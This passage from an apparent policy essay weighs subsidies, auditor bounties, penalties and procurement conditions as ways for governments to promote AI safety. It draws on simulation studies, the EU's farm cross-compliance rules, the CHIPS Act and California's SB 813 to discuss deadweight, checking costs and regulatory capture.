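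In a simulation of fifty regulators and fifty companies that tend to copy their more successful peers, bounties changed almost nothing. Withdrawable payments led many regulators to invest, though not all. Larger payments led more to invest, but also slowed companies down in cases where the risk was judged worth taking. Assuming that large language models carried a risk of about 50 per cent and that skipping precautions made a company four times faster, regulation mostly did harm. That result counts only the AI companies' own losses. The case for regulation became much stronger if disasters also did substantial harm to outsiders.

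The scheme depends on the government finding out about the accidents that regulators missed. This gives mandatory incident reports another use, since a report could show that an audit had failed. But an auditor that learns of a missed fault would lose money if the developer reported it, so the auditor has a reason to keep quiet. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) does not model collusion between regulators and companies. Its published version reports that the benefits shrink when ten companies share the market instead of fifty, and frontier AI has fewer than ten leading developers.

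For a state with a gift clause, the scheme has an advantage over a compliance subsidy because the money goes to the auditor, who has no existing duty to invest in better tests. In Illinois, if a thorough audit cost the auditor $400,000 more than a superficial one, a payment slightly above that difference would be enough, and the state could raise it from the developers.

### Paying only certified developers

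*Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, extends their earlier model of a race between AI developers. It compares subsidies that developers can use only for safety research, subsidies for developers whose plans meet a safety standard, and penalties for developers whose plans do not. In the model, all three improved safety more than a general discount on computing power. The subsidies tied to the standard and the penalties could be much more effective than the subsidies for safety research, both in safety gained and in cost.

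Suppose a developer plans to spend $10 million on safety and $90 million on performance. If the state refunds half its safety spending, the developer will probably do somewhat more safety work because that work is cheaper. But it could keep safety at $10 million and put the $5 million refund into performance. Suppose instead that the state offers $12 million to any developer whose plan includes at least $20 million for safety. The developer can spend $20 million on safety and still have $92 million for performance, so it accepts. The state has paid $12 million for $10 million of extra safety work.

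In their scheme, an outside auditor checks the level of safety a developer will reach after receiving the subsidy. The check is meant to avoid the problem in their first model, where subsidising the more careful developer often backfired. The auditor has to judge a plan before the developer carries it out, which would be hard with current methods for evaluating AI.

Deadweight is still a problem because a developer that had already planned to spend $20 million on safety would collect the $12 million without changing anything. A penalty for missing the standard avoids this and costs taxpayers little. The authors suggest that developers might even prefer a severe penalty, because each would know that its rivals faced it too. The certified subsidy makes most sense when the government cannot impose a penalty, for example on a developer in another country.

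### Cost, capture and politics

Each condition costs money to check. If checking a grant's terms takes $15,000 of official time, that is 15 per cent of a $100,000 grant but half of a $30,000 one. Partly for this reason, the EU exempted farmers from cross-compliance penalties if they were in a simplified scheme that paid at most €1,250 each. A 2014 attempt to simplify the rules cut the checklist for inspectors in Northern Ireland from 257 points to only 249. In the United States, the chairman of the Senate Agriculture Committee called the crop insurance condition "unneeded, costly, burdensome", according to Agri-Pulse's *Insurance conservation rule helps protect fragile land*. Neither the EU nor the American researchers had good figures for what farmers spent on complying, so nobody can say whether he was right. The sensible response is to use few conditions and to drop most of them for small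 grants.

Recipients also press governments to loosen conditions. After farmers protested across Europe, the European Commission proposed weaker conditions on farm subsidies on 15 March 2024. The law was published ten weeks later, almost unchanged from the proposal, and exempted farms of up to 10 hectares from the checks and penalties. AI developers might win looser conditions more easily than farmers did, because they are far fewer and richer and officials depend on them for technical knowledge.

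Certification can fail in a similar way. Under SB 813, developers choose and pay their own verifiers, a weakness typical of such schemes, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Henn, Larreguy and Marshall (2020) studied a Mexican programme in which municipal governments assessed their own investments in public services and outside institutions confirmed the results. It did not improve services on average, which they blame on opportunistic politicians and certifiers. Mazzucato and Rodrik argue, however, that governments need close contact with companies to design workable conditions, and that a passive state is more likely to end up serving business. That is a good reason for regulators to talk to developers, but it doesn't justify letting developers choose who certifies them.

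Governments can also use conditions to pursue aims unrelated to the grant. Companies that wanted more than $150 million under the CHIPS Act had to submit a plan to provide childcare for their workers, which critics thought had little to do with making chips. The US Supreme Court has set some limits on such conditions. In 2013 it struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS abroad had to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the rule regulated their speech outside the funded programme.

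Purchasing decisions give officials even more room to reward or punish particular companies. The federal government can label a company a supply chain risk, which discourages agencies from buying its products. Newsom's order directs California's chief information security officer to review new designations. If one seems improper, the order has state agencies make sure they can keep buying from the company. A developer could therefore lose federal contracts for a policy that California approves of.

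A condition requiring a company to obey an existing safety law is less open to this abuse, because the legislature has already decided what the company must do. But officials would still choose whose contracts to cancel. Cancelling contracts automatically after a court finds a serious breach would remove most of that choice, though it would also end contracts that the government could not easily replace.
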